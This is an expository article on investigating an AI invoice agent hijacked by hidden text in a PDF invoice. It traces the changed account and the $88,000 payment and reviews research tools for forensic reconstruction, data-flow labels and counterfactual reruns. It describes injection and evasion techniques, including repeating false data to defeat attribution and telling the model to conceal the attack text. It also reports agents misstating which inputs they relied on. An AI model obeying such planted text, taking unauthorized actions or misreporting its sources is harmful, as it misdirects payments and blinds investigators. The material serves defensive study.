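It is safer to limit what the investigating AI can read and do. It should have no permission to change records, send messages or close cases. By default, it could receive only the fields that the gateway generated, such as times, tool names and policy decisions, with a reference in place of the invoice's text. Tool call arguments can also contain an attacker's words, for example in a payment note, so the gateway should withhold free text there too.

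A reviewer can answer the most important questions with ordinary code, without any language model. A simple query can list every change of bank details in the log, with the old and new numbers and any approval, and it would find E4 regardless of the invoice's text. The reviewer can then open the original invoice in a viewer that displays hidden text.

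## Reconstructing the sequence of events

An investigator whose query finds E4 can see the changed account number, but not how it was changed or what happened next. Suppose the unpaid vendor sends a reminder 23 days after the payment, on December 28. (This date and the times and identifiers below are invented.) The company asks its bank to try to recall the money, and the investigation begins.

### Securing the evidence

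The company should first suspend the agent's access. Because the agent can request new tokens, an administrator has to disable its identity at the authorization server, along with any credentials it has for mail and accounting. The company should also stop all payments to this vendor, including those that employees make by hand, because the attacker's account is still in the vendor's record. Someone should save copies of the vendor's record, the agent and its memory before anyone corrects the record, reinstalls the agent or clears its memory.

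Investigators should next preserve the evidence, wherever it is. The company has the gateway's log, the original email and the accounting system's history of changes. The agent supplier may have the approval screen from E5, the model developer may have the model's inputs and outputs, and the bank has the payment order. If the developer deletes its copies after 30 days, the company has one week left to ask for them. Nian and colleagues warn that when several firms run parts of a system, each may hold only part of the trace. The company should therefore write to the supplier, the developer and the bank at once, giving the run number and the period it needs. Investigators should work on copies, and record the hash of each original and who supplied it.

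### One timeline from several logs

Each organization has its own clock and its own names for things. The supplier's log records that the controller approved the payment at 09:01:40, and the gateway's log records that the agent changed the account at 09:02:14. Based on these times, the agent appears to have changed the account after the approval, in which case the screen at E5 could not have displayed the change.

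To check this, the investigator looks for events that both systems recorded. The gateway sent the approval request at 09:04:05, and the supplier logged its arrival at 08:56:15. The gateway received the controller's answer at 09:09:30, and the supplier logged it at 09:01:40. Both gaps are 7 minutes and 50 seconds. A slow connection would have made one gap larger and the other smaller, so the supplier's clock was behind by that amount. The controller approved at 09:09:30, seven minutes after the change.

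Identifiers also need to be matched across systems. The gateway logs the run as 2205, the accounting system lists the vendor as V-1180, the supplier calls the approval 4471, and the bank has its own payment reference. The investigator makes a table that links these identifiers and notes which record establishes each link. A match based only on similar times and amounts is a guess, especially on a day when the company paid several invoices.

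### From the payment back to the request

With one timeline, the investigator can start at the payment and follow the attacker's account number backward:

- E7: The bank's record shows that $88,000 went to account ACCT-9921. The gateway's entry for this payment names the controller, the invoice agent and approval 4471.
- E6: Approval 4471 is linked to one tool call, with this amount and this account. The controller clicked at 09:09:30.
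- E5: The saved screen displays the vendor's name and the amount, but no account number.
- E4: At 09:02:14 the agent replaced ACCT-4407 with ACCT-9921. Nobody had approved this.
- E3: The vendor's record, as the agent read it, contained ACCT-4407. The new number must have come from somewhere else.
- E2: Among everything the agent had received by then, only the invoice contains ACCT-9921, in text that a normal viewer does not display. The mail server has the sender's address and the time of arrival.
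- E1: The controller asked the agent to process the day's invoices and did not mention bank details.

Working backward saves the investigator from reading every invoice in the batch, but it only uncovers events that contributed to this payment. If the hidden text had also told the agent to forward some emails, tracing the account number would not reveal that. After reaching E2, the investigator should work forward and list everything the agent did after it read the invoice.

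The investigator then lists the gaps, which are the periods and hand-offs that should have a record but don't. Here, nothing shows what the controller did in the five minutes between E5 and E6. The controller may have opened the vendor's record, which by then contained the attacker's account, or may have been away from their desk. For each gap, the list should include what could have happened, who might still have evidence of it and which conclusions depend on it. For example, the accounting system may log who viewed a vendor's record, which would fill this gap.

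The last step is to search for other runs that read the same document. Searching for the PDF's hash finds only exact copies, so changing one character per recipient will defeat it. The investigator should also search for the attacker's account number, the sender's address and a distinctive phrase from the hidden text. The search should cover the logs, other vendors' records and the agents' saved memory. The investigator should include runs in which an agent read the invoice and did nothing wrong, because they help test whether the hidden text caused the change in behavior.

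### Observed, inferred and unknown

An investigator who has done all this will be tempted to write that "the invoice tricked the agent into changing the account, and the controller approved the payment without knowing". That may be true, but the sentence mixes facts from the log with conclusions about them. A better report separates them:

| Status | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The agent changed the vendor's account from ACCT-4407 to ACCT-9921 at 09:02:14. | Gateway entry for E4; accounting system's history |
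| Observed | The approval screen displayed no account number. | Supplier's saved copy of the screen |
| Inferred | The agent took the new number from the invoice. | No other text it had received contained the number |
| Inferred | The controller did not know about the change. | The screen omitted it; a log of the controller viewing the vendor's record would cast doubt on this |
| Unknown | Whether the hidden instructions caused the change. | Requires a test |
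| Unknown | Who controls ACCT-9921. | Requires information from the receiving bank |

The third column lets someone who distrusts the investigator check each line, and it shows what would overturn an inference. The report should state which version of the evidence it relies on, because the supplier may send more records a week later that turn an inference into an observation.

A report of "nothing found" needs similar care. If the investigator searched a complete log for an approval of the new account and found none, that is an observation. If the log has no field for approvals, the investigator has observed only that the field is missing. If the supplier has the approval records and hasn't sent them, whether the account was approved is unresolved.

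### A correct guess is not a finding

Many companies will give this work to an AI system, which can read a long log in seconds. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such systems base their findings on the evidence. They studied evidence binding, which here means the link between an agent's citation and the record it refers to.

The researchers used saved runs from AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection in which AI agents do tasks at a simulated bank. They had asked each agent to write a short explanation before every tool call and to list the inputs it relied on, using labels such as "in-3". A separate table linked each label to a record. From 96 runs, half of them without any attack, they obtained 64 cases in which they could trace one value, such as the account number in a transfer. They chose the cases without regard to whether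 an attack had succeeded.

Two AI readers, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered three questions about each case: whether the value appeared in the user's own request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. The readers received the log of tool calls and the agent's explanation, with or without the table of labels. They could answer that the evidence was insufficient. Ordinary code had computed the correct answers from the complete records.

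In one case, an agent opened a bill, found an account number in it and sent money to that account, citing "in-3". Only the table showed that "in-3" was the bill. Sonnet correctly named the bill both with and without the table, but the evidence didn't support its answer when the table was missing.

In 28 of the 64 cases, the question about citations could not be answered without the table. (In the other 36, the agent had left no list of inputs, or the answer was "none" whatever the labels meant.) The readers did as follows in those 28 cases:

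| Reader | Table of labels | Correctly declined to answer | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that matched the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

(Luna's two remaining answers with the table were wrong in other ways.)

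Without the table, Sonnet found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases, so its 26 unsupported answers did not come from careless reading. In those answers, it apparently assumed that the agent had cited the record containing the value, which is usually a good guess.

Of the 26 guesses, 22 were right, but the four wrong ones looked the same, and someone with only Sonnet's evidence could not have told which to discard. An investigator usually has only one case. Suppose the day's batch had also included a small, genuine bill from the attacker with the same account number, and the agent had cited "in-3" when it changed the vendor's record. If "in-3" was the $88,000 invoice, this would point toward manipulation, but if it was the small bill, the change may have been the agent's own error. A reader that picks the more suspicious document will often be right, but its answer adds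 nothing to the initial suspicion, and the company has no record to show a supplier or insurer who disputes it.

Adding a second reader doesn't solve this, because two readers who make the same reasonable assumption will agree whether or not it is true. In 11 cases without the table, both readers gave the same unsupported answer, and it matched the full record.

Scoring the readers only on correctness would have missed most of the table's benefit. Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number justified by the evidence, including justified refusals to answer, from 26 to 49. Luna's matching answers rose from 43 to 49, and its justified answers from 38 to 49. Replacing the labels with random ones, which might have discouraged guessing, reduced Luna's unsupported answers in the 28 cases from 21 to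 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

Yun and colleagues also wrote a *deterministic comparator*, an ordinary program that searches for exact text and looks up labels in the table. It received the same evidence as the AI readers and was right in all 64 cases, with and without the table. Without the table, it declined to answer in exactly the 28 cases where declining was correct. With the table, it identified the cited source in 24 cases, reported that there was none in 22 and reported a missing list in 18. The AI readers still made 12 to 16 errors in 64 cases with the full table, most often by adding a record that did not belong or declining to answer when they had enough evidence.

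The comparator's perfect score overstates its ability, because the researchers had chosen questions that exact matching can answer. A space in the middle of an account number would have made it fail. But exact matching can answer many questions in a payment investigation, and for those a company should use a program like this one. An AI reader can suggest where to look, and the program can check whether the records support the suggestion.

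The study covers 13 tasks at one simulated bank, with no human investigators. The researchers withheld the table themselves, so the results don't show how often real companies lack one. A citation is also only the agent's statement about its sources, which may differ from what influenced the agent.

### Finding the faulty step in a long run

The invoice case has seven events, few enough for an investigator to read them all. An agent working for a day may take hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the step that went wrong. They call this *failure attribution*.

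*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that started most of this work. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, the aim is to name the responsible agent and the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the invoice case, assuming the bill was genuine, the decisive error is E4, because the money would have gone to the vendor if the agent had left the account unchanged. Three human experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step.

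Newer models do much better without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked them to identify the faulty step. Claude Opus 5 found it in 50.8% of the benchmark's short runs and 35.7% of its long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52.4% and 35.7%, respectively.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out how the steps in a run depend on each other. It first links each request to its result, and each piece of information to the later steps that used it. It then looks for steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces where each error came from and whether later steps adopted or corrected it. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA traced the total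 back through these steps and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

With three models, DeFA found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of the Who&When failures. Removing its two graphs of dependencies and errors lowered the best result from 52.7% to 36.4%. On written runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA found the exact step in 76.3% to 80.3% of failures. Researchers created those failures by inserting errors into runs, which may make them easier to find than natural failures. In the longest Who&When runs, with 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

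The most recent results, from November 2026, show the same weakness. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) links steps through hand-offs between agents and through distinctive values that recur, such as identifiers, much as an investigator follows an account number through a log. It found the exact step in 44.6% to 46.7% of the Who&When failures, including 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 runs that average 156 steps, it found the exact step in 21.8% with one model and 23.6% with another. No other method tested on LongRCA did better, but only about a third of CoLFA's answers were within five steps of the error, and the average miss was 35 steps. Length may not be the only reason for the lower scores, because the model had the correct answer to the original task on Who&When but not on LongRCA.

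At these rates, an automated answer for a long run is only a suggestion about where to start reading. It is more useful for shorter runs, since DeFA's answer was within three steps of the error in about 70% of the Who&When failures. These benchmarks also consist mainly of ordinary mistakes rather than attacks, and they attribute failures only to agents. A method of this kind could point to E4, but not to whoever designed the approval screen.

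### Graphs of a run

DeFA's graphs are temporary aids for finding an error. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a graph as the standard form for the evidence itself. The graph is called Agent-BOM, after the "bill of materials" that lists a product's components.

Agent-BOM's graph consists of *nodes* joined by *edges*. Some nodes represent things that exist before a run starts, such as the model, its standing instructions, its tools and its long-term memory. Others represent what happens during the run: outside content, the agent's goal, its context, its reasoning, decisions, actions and their results. The edges record how one node led to another, which tool an action used, what it read from or wrote to memory, and what one agent passed to another. Both nodes and edges can carry security details, such as whether a source is trusted and whether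 a user confirmed an action.

Part of the graph for the invoice case would look like this:

```
invoice (E2) -> context -> decision -> change of account (E4)
             -> vendor's record -> payment (E7)
```

The graph links E4 directly to E7, even if many unrelated entries separate them in a log sorted by time. The link is the vendor's record, which the agent wrote to at E4 and the payment used at E7.

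An audit of the graph has four stages. The investigator picks a suspicious node, such as E4, and traces backward to its source, an invoice from an unverified sender. They then trace forward from E4 to find the consequences, including the $88,000 payment and any later payment to the same vendor. Finally, they check the attached details against a rule. If the rule requires approval for a change of bank details and the node for E4 has none, the agent broke the rule. Li and colleagues want investigators to use the graph to answer six questions: where the risk entered, how it developed, whether it persisted in memory, whether it spread to other agents, why the dangerous action happened and what harm resulted.

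Agent-BOM reconstructed all four staged attacks in a test on the AI assistant OpenClaw. Four attacks are too few to establish an error rate, and the design assumes that the system collecting the evidence is secure.

A graph can also make inferred edges look as certain as recorded ones. The edge from a tool call to its result comes from the log, but the edge from the invoice to the decision may come from a language model's reading of the agent's written reasoning. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so someone has to infer those links. An investigator should mark inferred edges, just as the written findings separate inferences from observations.

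### Tracing an injected instruction

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph specifically to trace indirect prompt injection. The investigator starts with a suspicious tool call, and AgentTracer finds the preceding user request and examines only the log between the two. It uses the agent's written reasoning to work out which document or result led to each call. It then compares each call with what the user had authorized, including the type of action, its target and any limits on it. Finally, it follows the chain of unauthorized calls back from the suspicious call to the earliest one.

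If this path starts with outside content, AgentTracer reports an injection and gives the line where the content entered the log. If it starts anywhere else, AgentTracer does not report an injection, because the agent may have misunderstood its task or made a mistake. The same caution is sensible when people investigate by hand.

In tests on 600 successful attacks, AgentTracer identified the correct entry line 94% of the time and recovered about 90% of the calls that made up each attack. The researchers had mixed the attacks into five months of normal logs, with about 3,000 harmless calls for each malicious one. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it found the entry line in 94. Two general-purpose agents that read the raw logs, Codex and OpenClaw, found it in 70 and 69, and Agent-BOM in 43. (The researchers had to rebuild some rival methods from published descriptions, so those scores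 may be too low.)

These results are far better than those for long runs in general, partly because the investigator already knows which call is suspicious and the program can ignore most of the log. Every suspicious call in these tests came from a real attack, so the tests don't show how often AgentTracer would attribute an agent's own mistake to an injection, which a supplier or an insurer would want to know. In 100 runs without attacks, AgentTracer wrongly marked 3.5% of the legitimate steps as unauthorized, but the researchers did not trace those steps further.

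AgentTracer works best if the agent's reasoning is in the log. When Yao and colleagues linked calls only by chronological order, the share of correct entry lines fell from 91% to 74%. AgentTracer may also miss attacks that use false facts. If a user asks an agent to pay a particular bill, AgentTracer lets the bill supply the payee and the amount, so a forged account number in the bill's visible text would probably count as authorized. AgentTracer should still catch E4, because a request to process invoices does not authorize an edit to a vendor's record.

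An instruction can also enter in one run and take effect in a later one, for example through a note in the agent's memory. AgentTracer found the entry point in more than 85% of 45 such cases, but its developers consider that sample too small to generalize from.

### When the logs are missing

If the company had no gateway and the supplier had already deleted its records, some of the seven events would still have left traces elsewhere. The bank would have a record of the payment from E7, the accounting system's history might show the change at E4, and the original invoice might still be in the mailbox. The controller might remember the screen from E5. The exact text the model received would be gone, along with the records of any failed calls. The investigator could establish that someone using the agent's account changed the vendor's details soon after a malicious invoice arrived, but would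 have to infer much of the rest.

Sometimes the only surviving record is a piece of text, such as a report that several agents wrote together and somebody pasted into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called *implicit execution tracing* for finding out which agent wrote which part. Each agent gets a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words as it writes. A reader won't notice the shift, but an auditor who has the keys can measure which agent's pattern best fits each passage and where the text changes from one agent to another. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent.

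The researchers then tried to diagnose failures from the Who&When benchmark after removing the agents' names from the transcripts. With the names included, three standard methods had identified the responsible agent in only 35% to 54% of cases. Without them, that fell to between 0% and 4.2%. Implicit execution tracing raised it to between 21.5% and 24.5%, recovering roughly half of the lost accuracy. The exact step remained hard to find, and the methods identified it in only 4% to 15% of cases with tracing and 3% to 10% without.

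An answer that is wrong three times out of four can't support an accusation, though it may help an investigator decide whom to ask for records. The method also has to be in place before the incident, and every agent has to cooperate. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not consider attackers who try to remove or forge it. The method would be of little use for E4 or E7, because an agent entering an account number has no choice of wording that could carry a pattern. It might show which agent wrote the summary at E5, but not what the summary left out.

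## Testing whether the manipulated input caused the action

An agent that processes a day's invoices makes every payment after reading an invoice, so the order of E2 and E7 is weak evidence of why it paid the attacker. If the $88,000 bill was genuine, the agent would have paid it anyway, and the hidden text changed only the receiving account. Li and colleagues, who proposed the Agent-BOM graph, point out that the same logged action can follow from a user's request or from poisoned content, and that logs rarely show which.

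Agents also make mistakes without being manipulated. In the simulated bank in Yun and colleagues' study of citations, 23 of 694 completed runs ended in an unauthorized action, and in at least five of those 23 the agent never received any attack text. An investigator who later found a malicious document in such an agent's mailbox could easily blame the document for an error the agent would have made anyway.

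Investigators should therefore test whether the agent would still have replaced ACCT-4407 with ACCT-9921 if the hidden text had been absent. Evidence can come from labels that record where data originated, repeated runs without the text, scores for each passage's influence, and the model's written reasoning.

### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* is a method from the 1970s that labels each piece of data and passes the label on to anything a program makes from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI agents in a system called FIDES. The simplest label for tracing manipulated input marks data as "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything made from both kinds is untrusted. A more informative label lists everyone who could have written the data. When the software combines two pieces of data, it merges their lists.

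With lists of this kind, the attacker's account number would leave the following trail:

- E2: The software that fetches the invoice labels its text {invoice sender}.
- E3: The vendor's record, with ACCT-4407, has the label {accounting staff}.
- E4: The model has now read the controller's request, the invoice and the record, so its tool call gets the label {controller, accounting staff, invoice sender}. The accounting system stores ACCT-9921 with this label.
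- E7: The agent takes the account number from the vendor's record. The label comes with it and now applies to the payment too.

At E7 the number matches the vendor's altered record, but the label shows that an outsider could have written it. FIDES can also block a consequential tool call unless the call and all its arguments are trusted, which would have stopped E4. But the audit trail continues past E4 only if the accounting system stores the label with the number, and ordinary accounting software has no field for the label.

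An untrusted label proves only that the sender *could* have influenced the payment. A trusted label is stronger evidence because it shows that no outside text reached the value, provided that every source is labeled correctly and the software tracks every step. Both conditions can fail. Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES records labels and policy decisions for each call. But if a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats it as trusted, so if that tool read the invoices, every step of the attack would appear trusted.

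### When everything becomes untrusted

A language model mixes everything it reads, and nobody can tell from outside which parts it used. FIDES therefore gives a model's output the combined label of its whole input. Microsoft acknowledges that once one untrusted item enters a run, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes that item. After E2, the agent's payments to every other vendor would also have the attacker's label, even the correct ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this *label explosion*, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Summaries contribute to it because, as Shah and Kathrotia note, a single untrusted document marks the whole summary as untrusted. They suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately.

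FIDES limits the spread by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. It stores the text in a variable, and the main model receives only the variable's name. If the main model needs a fact from the text, a second model without tools reads the variable and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The software can then label the decision to make a call separately from the call's values. In the invoice case, a trusted decision with an untrusted account number would mean that outside text supplied the number but did not prompt the call.

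CaMeL, a related design, separates the two even more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program with all the steps, while a second model processes the documents but has no tools. The documents can affect which of the program's branches runs, but cannot add a step. If the saved program contained no step for changing a vendor's account, an investigator can conclude that something other than the hidden text caused E4.

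If the program did contain such a step, for example "if the invoice shows a different account, update the record", a forged number alone would trigger it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this *branch steering*, in which the attacker sends the agent down a harmful path that the plan already allowed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) also counts it as a breach if false observations change the values in an approved action. The false-fact version of the invoice attack would work this way, and CaMeL's separation alone does not prevent it.

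Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then pasted its summary into a request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction and sent the email. A revised protocol prevented this by passing data, with its labels, separately from instructions. On the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the new protocol. Investigators who find a trusted label on content from another agent should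 check it against the sending agent's log.

Labels that stay attached to data as it moves between products would help with this. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a way to attach them to tool calls and results in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. GitHub's tools have experimental support for this method.

### Influence that copies no text

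An account number is easy to trace because the agent has to copy it exactly. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies on this. The system compares each value in a tool call with values the agent has already received, and links any match to its origin. It also searches for protected data, such as passwords, in a fixed set of re-encoded forms, but this search misses data that has been paraphrased, translated or split up.

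Matching the hidden text against the agent's tool calls can't always show whether the text influenced the agent. Suppose the text tells the agent that this vendor's bank changes need no confirmation call, and the agent skips the call. The text changed the outcome, but none of it appears in any tool call. Costa and colleagues prove their secrecy guarantee only for direct flows of data, not for information that passes through the agent's choice of actions.

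*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that checks saved logs for signs that manipulated input influenced an agent's action. It looks first for copied text, then for text with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the tool call if the suspect document had contained something neutral. In a test of 400 scenarios, 200 of which involved real influence, NeuroTaint missed 13 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, a system built to block risky calls, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison favors NeuroTaint because FIDES was not built to explain finished runs and because Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint looks for.

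In NeuroTaint's last step, the language model also only predicts what the agent would have done, and nobody runs the agent to check. The log that the model reads may contain the attacker's text, which could mislead the model as well as the agent.

Even imperfect records of where data came from are valuable. Shah and Kathrotia put faults into 120 runs of their own test system and tried to trace each failure to its source. They found the right step in 98.3% of the runs with full records, but in only 48.3% when the records lacked the fields that link each output to its inputs.

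### Running the agent again without the text

A counterfactual rerun tests the claim directly. For the invoice case, investigators could proceed as follows:

1. Restore the agent's model, settings, instructions and memory as they were at E1, in a sandbox with copies of the mail and accounting systems.
2. Run the agent 20 times with the original invoice.
3. Run it 20 times with a copy of the invoice from which they have deleted only the hidden text.
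4. In each group, count the runs in which the agent switches the vendor to ACCT-9921 and submits the payment.

They must leave the rest of the invoice alone. If they deleted all of it, payments to the attacker would fall to zero because there would be no bill to pay. They also can't rerun the controller, so the sandbox has to approve every request automatically. The test therefore measures only the agent's behavior, not what a person would have done at E6.

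Suppose the agent pays the attacker in 14 of the 20 runs with the hidden text and in one of the 20 without it (invented numbers). The rates are 0.70 and 0.05, and investigators can calculate:

```
(0.70 - 0.05) / 0.70 = 0.93 (rounded)
```

This is a lower bound on the probability that the text was *necessary*, meaning that a payment which occurred with the text would not have occurred without it. Suppose 70 of 100 runs with the text pay the attacker, and about five would still do so if the same 100 runs could be repeated without it. Even if all five are among the 70, the other 65 payments needed the text, and 65 out of 70 is 93%. The share is higher if some of the five are among the remaining 30 runs, where the text would have *prevented* a payment to the attacker. If the text never prevents such a payment, 93% is the exact figure.

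The calculation assumes that the reruns match the conditions of the original run, that the deletion changed nothing else of importance, and that the runs did not affect each other. It also treats the observed rates as the true ones. Twenty runs of each kind are enough to show that the text made a difference, since chance alone would produce a split this lopsided only about once in 50,000 tries, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The 95% range is about 48% to 85% for the first rate and about 1% to 24% for the second. Using the least favorable end of each range lowers the bound from 0.93 to about 0.51. With 200 runs of each kind and the same observed rates, this lower bound would be about 0.86.

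An attack that seldom works is harder to confirm. If the agent paid the attacker in three of 20 runs with the text and in none of 20 without it, the formula would give 1.0. But chance alone would put all three payments in the first group about 12% of the time. Investigators should report the counts along with the result.

A necessary cause is rarely the only one. If investigators removed the agent's permission to edit vendor records and reran the agent, payments to the attacker would probably also fall to zero. The company's configuration and the attacker's text were both necessary, and separate legal tests determine which of them counts as a legal cause.

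### Which step, and which of two causes

Investigators can also rerun the agent from a particular step. Shah (2026; not Kathrotia's co-author) does this for each step in turn in *Causal Agent Replay*. Rerunning from an early step also redoes everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the last step at which rerunning still changes the outcome. In the invoice case, with automatic approval, this would be the decision at E4, because by E5 the attacker's account is already in the record and rerunning the later steps would normally lead to the same payment.

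Two causes may also work only together. Suppose the agent changes the account only if the invoice's hidden text and a false note in its memory agree. Removing either one prevents the change, so each appears fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility with the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory that averages the effect of each cause over all combinations of the others. In a simulated run with two equal causes and one irrelevant step, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the causes and roughly zero to the irrelevant step. The method has passed tests like this, where the right answer is known in advance, but Shah used imitation tools throughout and did not apply it to a real incident.

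A complete rerun can differ from the original for harmless reasons, such as the agent opening the invoices in a different order. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the agent the original history up to one decision and repeating only that decision, with any commands in outside text weakened. *AgentSentry* (2026) repeats a decision several times without real side effects, including with the user's request replaced by a fixed placeholder. If the agent still tries to change the account after the controller's request is removed, the invoice is probably causing the decision.

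Keeping the history fixed isolates one decision, but that history may already contain the effect of the attacker's text. If the hidden text led the agent to write "bank change confirmed" in its notes before E4, deleting the text from the invoice but keeping the notes could make the text look harmless. Investigators should run both kinds of test if they can.

### Why a rerun may differ from the original run

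A model's word choice is usually partly random. Developers can reduce this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, but Shah explains that a hosted model's output can still vary, because tiny rounding differences depend on how the server groups requests. Some of the newest models do not offer the setting. Yun and colleagues warn that a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed do not guarantee repeatable results. Shah got exact repeats by running a model locally with a fixed seed and one request at a time. With a hosted model, a single rerun is weak evidence about whether the manipulated input caused the action, whether or not the action recurs.

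A rerun can mislead investigators if the data has changed since the original run. By December 28, when the investigation starts, the vendor's record already contains ACCT-9921, the account the hidden text asked for. If the sandbox used the current record, the agent would have nothing to change. Investigators would count zero changes in 20 runs and might wrongly conclude that the invoice did not cause the original change. The sandbox has to return the record as the agent saw it at E3. Saved replies are enough as long as the agent makes the same requests as before. For any new request, investigators need a copy of the accounting system restored to the morning of December 5.

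The model's server can also retain data that no longer appears in the text sent to it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open models in which data left over from an abandoned attempt changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases. Clearing the server's temporary memory fixed all 25. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in long sessions where software has undone some steps, so it matters most when the agent retried something before E4.

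The supplier may also have retired the model. A newer version is a poor substitute, because its developer may have trained it to resist this attack. In tests by Cai and colleagues, NeuroTaint detected influence in 94% of the scenarios designed to contain it when the agent used GPT-4.1 mini, but in only 55% when it used Claude Opus 4.6. They think the stronger model probably stopped some of the attacks before they reached a harmful call. So if the newer version never pays the attacker, that doesn't show what the old version would have done. On the day the company requests the logs, it should also ask the supplier to keep the old version available.

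Yun and colleagues attempted a removal experiment on their only eligible case. They ran it twice unchanged and twice with the suspect input removed, and the incident did not recur in any of the four runs. Because it had not recurred even with the input present, they reported that they could not identify an effect of removing it. A follow-up of 48 runs produced no confirmed incident either. Two runs per condition were unlikely to settle the question, since a text that triggers the action 70% of the time still fails twice in a row 9% of the time. For the same reason, a company cannot rule out an invoice as the cause because a few reruns failed to reproduce the attack.

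### Scoring the passages

A rerun needs a suspect. If the agent had read hundreds of pages before E4, investigators could use *passage attribution* to find the parts that most influenced the tool call. The simplest version leaves out one passage at a time:

```
score of passage i = log P(call | all text) - log P(call | all text except i)
```

A passage can be scored by how much less likely the model is to make the exact tool call when the passage is removed. This takes less computation than a rerun because the software calculates the probability of one known call instead of generating whole new runs. ContextCite (2024) removes many random combinations of sentences and fits a simple linear model to the results, which gives each sentence a weight. TracLLM (2025) is designed for long inputs, and its intended uses include post-attack forensics. It scores groups of passages, then divides the highest-scoring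 groups further.

An attacker can lower these scores by repeating the false information. If an invoice has the false account number in both its hidden text and its visible footer, the agent can still find it when either passage is removed, so both passages get a low score. ContextCite is less affected because some of its random combinations leave out both passages, but fewer combinations leave out every copy as the number of copies grows.

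When the agent runs on a closed model, investigators often can't get the probabilities they need from the supplier, so they may have to use an open model as a stand-in. The scores then show what would have influenced the stand-in, which may respond to the same invoice differently from the model that acted.

An agent can also get a high score when it has acted properly. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested this with 24 sets of matched cases. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay Alice. In one version the user's request includes Alice's account number, and in another the agent gets the same number from the bank's own lookup tool. The payment is identical and authorized both times. The score compares the influence of the user's request with that of outside text, and it shifted toward "attack" in all 24 sets when the number came from the tool. This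 held with two scoring models. Changing the recipient to Mallory, whom the user had not authorized, also moved the score toward "attack", but by less on average than changing the source of the account number did.

No cut-off reliably separated authorized actions from unauthorized ones. A cut-off that flagged no authorized actions missed most of the unauthorized ones. The same problem appeared in benchmark tasks without an attack. The user's request was the dominant influence in 75% of decisions when the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 17% when the agent had to look it up.

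A genuine invoice should influence a payment, since it supplies the amount and the reason. Investigators can use a score to find where ACCT-9921 came from, but they need the controller's request and the company's rules to determine whether the agent was allowed to get it from that source. Counterfactual tests of single decisions have a similar limit. When Ahad and colleagues gave AttriGuard matched actions, it blocked 47.1% of the authorized ones and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

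### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the reasoning before E4 included "the invoice instructs me to update the bank details", investigators would be tempted to conclude that the invoice caused E4. But some suppliers return only a summary of the reasoning, or none, and a summary can omit that sentence.

The agent's reasoning may also leave out the input that influenced it. In a separate set of 54 runs with attack text, Yun and colleagues recorded four unauthorized actions. They had asked the agent to list the inputs behind each action. In all four cases, the list for the harmful action omitted the document containing the attack, though the agent had cited that document earlier in two of them. These were short explanations written on request by one model on one task, so they don't show how common such omissions are. He and colleagues warn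 that a hijacked model can make up a plausible justification for what the attacker wanted. An attacker can also instruct the model not to mention the attack text, as in the EchoLeak email.

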